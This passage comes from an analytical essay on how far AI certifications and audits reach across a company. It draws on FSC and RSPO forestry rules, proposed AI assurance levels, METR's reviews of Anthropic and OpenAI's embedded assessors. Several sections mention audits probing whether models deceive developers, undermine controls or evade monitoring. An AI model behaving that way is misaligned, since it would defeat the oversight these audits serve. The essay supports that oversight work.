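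However, the missing record would show only that no auditor had examined the ranking tool, not whether Larkin had tested it for bias or ignored complaints about it. The case of APP's paper mills showed that correct chain-of-custody records reveal nothing about the rest of a company. Larkin could likewise keep perfect records for every copy of its chatbot and still sell a ranking tool that discriminates against older applicants.

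## Requirements and audits that reach the rest of the organization

The retailer could learn something about Larkin's ranking tool from the chatbot's certificate if Larkin could lose that certificate over how it runs its other systems. FSC tried to create such a link for forests more than twenty years ago, but later replaced that policy with another.

### FSC's rule against the "small model operation"

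FSC's founders argued about partial certification from 1993 onward. They worried that a timber company would get one well-run forest certified and use it to distract from the rest. FSC's *Partial Certification of Large Ownerships* (2000) quotes the by-law meant to stop this. It describes producers with "a small model operation meeting FSC requirements" whose other operations are unacceptable. To join FSC, a timber company had to get a significant part of its production forest certified, normally within two years, and commit to certifying everything it owned or fully controlled.

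A company that wanted a certificate but not membership had no such obligation. FSC defended the difference by saying that members have substantial rights, such as standing for its board. That makes sense for running an association, but it does little to help buyers, who see the same logo whether or not the company is a member.

Non-members did have to give the certification body a complete list of the forests for which they had some responsibility, and explain why they had left any out of the certification. The certification body recorded the list and the explanation in its report. It also had to judge whether the company's conduct in the excluded forests undermined its long-term commitment to FSC's principles.

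A company failed this test only if its bad practice elsewhere was so serious or so frequent that it showed an unwillingness to comply. FSC gives the example of a company that applies to certify Unit A while studying genetically modified trees, which FSC forbids, in a small part of Unit B. The certification body could accept that, but if all the company's other forests used only modified trees, the certificate for Unit A would be in doubt.

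Certification bodies relied on comments from local people and campaigners, rather than inspections, to learn about the uncertified forests. This works best where people are already watching and willing to reply, but nobody replied when the auditor of Industrial Forest Plantation asked for comments.

FSC also limited how finely a company could divide its land. A company could have properties certified separately if different managers ran them, but it could not have the conifers and broadleaved trees certified separately on one estate run by one team. By the same rule, if one Larkin team built both the chatbot and the coding assistant, Larkin would have to submit both or neither.

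FSC would not make non-members certify the rest of their land by a deadline, because it saw no fair way to set one. A company with 100,000 certified hectares might lose its certificate for missing a target of 150,000, while a neighbor with only 50,000 kept its certificate. FSC also argued that certification should pay for itself. Managers would then extend it without being forced to, and making them pay for more when it was losing money would be counterproductive.

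### From commitments to prohibited conduct

The membership requirement, the strictest part of the system, became invalid in 2008. By then FSC was working on a different approach. A draft listed five activities that companies must not be involved in, directly or indirectly. TTJ, a timber trade magazine, linked the draft to concerns about greenwashing and reported that FSC's British office was seeking a compromise with chain-of-custody certificate holders in Britain.

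According to a version history from FSC (2022), the board approved the essentials of the Policy for Association in July 2009, with six unacceptable activities instead of five. These activities include illegal logging, violating human rights in forestry and converting significant areas of natural forest. The board approved the details of how to apply it in September 2011. A later draft defined "corporate group" to settle which companies the policy covers, the kind of question that arose over Asia Pulp and Paper and Domtar.

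The old policy required a company to show some commitment to good forestry on all its land. The new one lets it manage its uncertified forests badly in many ways, provided it avoids the six activities. The new standard is lower but clearer, and FSC can enforce it by cutting all ties with the group.

FSC reviewed the old policy in 2021. In the public consultation that summer, 23 respondents supported withdrawing it and 7 were opposed. The policy and standards committee recommended withdrawal in September, and the board approved it in December, according to FSC's record of the review.

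There were good reasons to withdraw the policy. It interpreted a criterion from an older version of FSC's principles, and half of it explained a membership rule that no longer existed. The Policy for Association covered the worst conduct. Certification bodies also had little basis for judging "commitment" in forests they had never visited.

But the Policy for Association does not replace everything in the old policy. A list of the excluded forests and the reasons for excluding them could help a buyer even if nobody had done anything as bad as the six activities. In a statement on Russia, FSC also acknowledged that partial certification could put the integrity of its system at risk in countries where law enforcement is weak.

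### A timetable for the uncertified plantations

The palm-oil scheme RSPO adopted the kind of deadline that FSC had rejected. A company that certifies some of its plantations must publish a timetable for certifying the rest. In the meantime, the uncertified plantations must meet minimum conditions. They must not have replaced primary forest or land of high conservation value since November 2005, and the company must be resolving any land conflicts, labor disputes and breaches of the law there.

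Progress has been slow. In Carlson and colleagues' Indonesian data, more than half of the members' plantations were still uncertified in 2015, six years after the first certificate there. Some of these plantations may not have been due for certification yet, because companies joined in different years and set their own deadlines. A company can also make its deadline easy to meet by choosing a distant one.

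The minimum conditions probably matter more to a buyer than the timetable, because they apply from the start. They may also help explain why Heilmayr and colleagues found no shift of clearing to uncertified land.

### What four levels of audit could establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

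| Level | What the auditor examines | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, for a few weeks, with limited internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems; staff who don't follow the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | One or more systems and wider company practice, for months, with staff interviews | The company's own test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release rules | Faults in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
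| AAL-3 | Potentially everything, over several years | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Everything, continuously, with checks on the hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor's findings about the company cover only how it applied its processes to the audited system, so an AAL-1 report on Larkin's chatbot would be no more useful to the retailer than the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. At AAL-2, the auditor could say something about Larkin's release rules in general, assuming the sampled systems were typical. Only AAL-3 covers every system unless someone gives a reason to leave it out.

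Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. They describe their cost figures as very uncertain. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations could gain from more demand for audits.

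### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier review among the first AAL-1 audits.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, but it also had its own test results. Anyone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not have learned about these problems.

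*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different danger, that models might act against their developers' intentions and cause catastrophic harm. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

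Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

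METR now has better terms with Anthropic, which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic", 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

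Deeper access has produced conclusions that readers can't fully check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

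On 15 July 2026, the date the August report applies to, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. A certificate limited to products on sale would have left that model out.

METR also ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, looking at the AI agents these companies use internally and the risk that the agents might act against the company's wishes. Such a study has an advantage over a certificate because the evaluator asks every company about the same danger, so a company can't simply offer its best product for inspection.

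A review of the whole company can still leave out some kinds of harm. METR's reviews concern catastrophes, so a retailer could not learn from a favorable one whether a hiring tool built on one of these models treats older applicants fairly.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, each with its own task.

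Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people in charge of them, has the broadest audit. Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine OpenAI's controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.

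METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes Goodfire's role but thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest assignment and has published its terms in detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and similar behavior. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, who will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may ask for more access and will publicly report any requests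 OpenAI refuses.

Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. The public report could therefore be accurate about every model it covers and still leave out the model that worried the assessors most. A customer might not realize this without reading the terms.

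Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Critics say this falls far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Transluce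 says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The assessors have barely started, so there are no findings to judge the arrangement by. Apollo's four months of work run into 2027, and Transluce intends to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment early that year. As planned, Apollo's work looks closest to AAL-2 because it lasts for months and includes internal records and conversations with staff. Transluce's pilot is nearer to AAL-1 in length, though it involves more internal material than most outside tests.

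Assessments that each cover one part of a company carry the same risk of misleading customers as certificates do. OpenAI could truthfully announce next year that four independent organizations had assessed its safety. A customer could easily think they had assessed the whole company, when each had studied one part of it.

### Grading companies from public information

An outsider can also rate a company without its permission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades leading developers. For the December 2025 edition, the panel considered 35 indicators in six areas, using mainly public documents and some companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received grades around D.

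The companies don't choose whether to appear in the index or what it covers, so they can't pick a flattering scope. A buyer can also compare the companies' grades.

However, the panel grades what companies disclose, so a developer with well-written policies will score higher than one that says little, whatever its staff actually do. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues suggests how much this can matter, since Anthropic's monitoring looked worse once they had seen the unpublished examples. A single grade also combines very different results. The two C+ grades hide the fact that no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

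The index covers only the largest developers, so the retailer would not find Larkin in it. If Larkin licensed its base model from one of them, the retailer might learn a little about that supplier from its grade, but nothing about how Larkin turned the model into a tool for ranking applicants.

### Objections to auditing whole companies

Even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe might cost a small supplier like Larkin more than it earns from the product. If large customers insisted on such an audit, they would end up buying from large suppliers. FSC allowed for this problem in 2000, when it accepted that community forests with little money might need more than two years to certify everything.

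Brundage and colleagues aim their proposal at frontier developers, where the possible harm is greatest and $1 million is a small expense. For other companies, the requirement should depend on which systems fall outside the certificate's scope. Larkin should have to do more than a firm with a single product, because its other systems include one that helps decide who gets a job and one that reads skin lesions.

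Confidentiality is a harder problem, because some of what an auditor needs to see would help competitors or thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as company-owned laptops for auditors, secure rooms, and full reports for boards and regulators with a redacted version for everyone else. They add that auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. METR's practice of stating whether redactions affected its conclusions also helps. Buyers still have to trust the evaluator, but they can tell how much they are taking on trust.

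A verdict on a whole company can also hide one dangerous system, which is portfolio blindness on a larger scale. Suppose a company has 200 systems, one of them dangerous, and an auditor examines 20 chosen at random. The auditor has a 90% chance of missing the dangerous one. A favorable verdict would then cover all 180 unexamined systems, including the dangerous one, and its customers would have more reason to trust it than if there had been no audit.

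Auditors can reduce this risk by first examining the systems that could do the most harm, then sampling the rest at random. They should also publish a list of the systems they examined and report the worst result alongside the overall one. A retailer could then check whether the ranking tool was examined. A good audit of a single product is still more useful to someone buying that product than a good opinion of the company.

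### Conditions for a single-system certificate

Larkin does not need a million-dollar audit to give the retailer better information. Its certification body could attach a page like this to the chatbot's certificate:

> This certificate does not cover all of Larkin's AI systems. The applicant-ranking tool is left out because its test records from before 2025 are incomplete, and Larkin plans to submit it by June 2027. The fraud detector is left out because no customer has asked for certification, and Larkin has set no date for submitting it. Tarn Assurance drew the fraud detector by lot for a spot check on 4 May and found no major failures. The coding assistant is left out because Larkin plans to replace it this year, and the skin-lesion reader because another body assesses it under medical-device law. Larkin also has eleven tools in use for its own staff, none of which has been examined. For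 each of these systems, Larkin has declared that a named person is responsible for it, that someone tests it before each release, that users can report problems, and that there is a plan to correct every serious known fault.

The list and the reasons come from FSC's 2000 policy. They cost almost nothing, and from them the retailer would immediately learn that nobody had audited the ranking tool and that its records had gaps. Larkin might give a harmless reason instead of the real one, but that would be a false statement to its auditor, which is riskier than saying nothing.

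The declaration is a minimum standard, like the one the RSPO sets for uncertified plantations. It should judge incidents by their seriousness and frequency, as FSC's test does, rather than require that a system has had none, which would reward companies for not recording them. One late repair to the coding assistant should not threaten the chatbot's certificate, but evidence that Larkin routinely ignores complaints about its other four systems should.

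A date for the next audit is worth including, but for the reasons FSC gave, Larkin should not lose the certificate just for missing it. Publishing the original date next to any new one would be enough to show buyers whether the company keeps its promises.

The spot check would add the most. In the earlier calculation with ten systems, a company that had picked one sound system to certify left a buyer with a probability of 0.565 that any other system was sound. Now let the certification body draw one of the other nine at random, and let it pass. The probability that the company is careful becomes

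(0.507 × 0.889) / (0.507 × 0.889 + 0.493 × 0.232) ≈ 0.80,

and each of the eight remaining systems is sound with a probability of about 0.76. One extra audit therefore makes up for the company's freedom to choose the first system. If the drawn system fails, the probability that the company is careful drops to 0.13. A careless company would fail the draw 77% of the time, which should discourage some of them from applying.

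The calculation assumes an accurate audit, and a real spot check would be shorter and less reliable than a full audit. It would still be better evidence than the comments that FSC's certification bodies relied on.

None of these conditions is in ISO/IEC 42001, and a certification body that imposed them alone would probably lose clients to less demanding rivals. Large buyers could write them into their contracts now, and a registry such as the Cloud Security Alliance's could require the list before publishing an entry. The conditions work only if the list is complete, because an auditor can't select a system that Larkin has not declared. If an undeclared system is discovered, the certification body should suspend the chatbot's certificate until Larkin has explained the omission, even if nothing is wrong with the chatbot itself.
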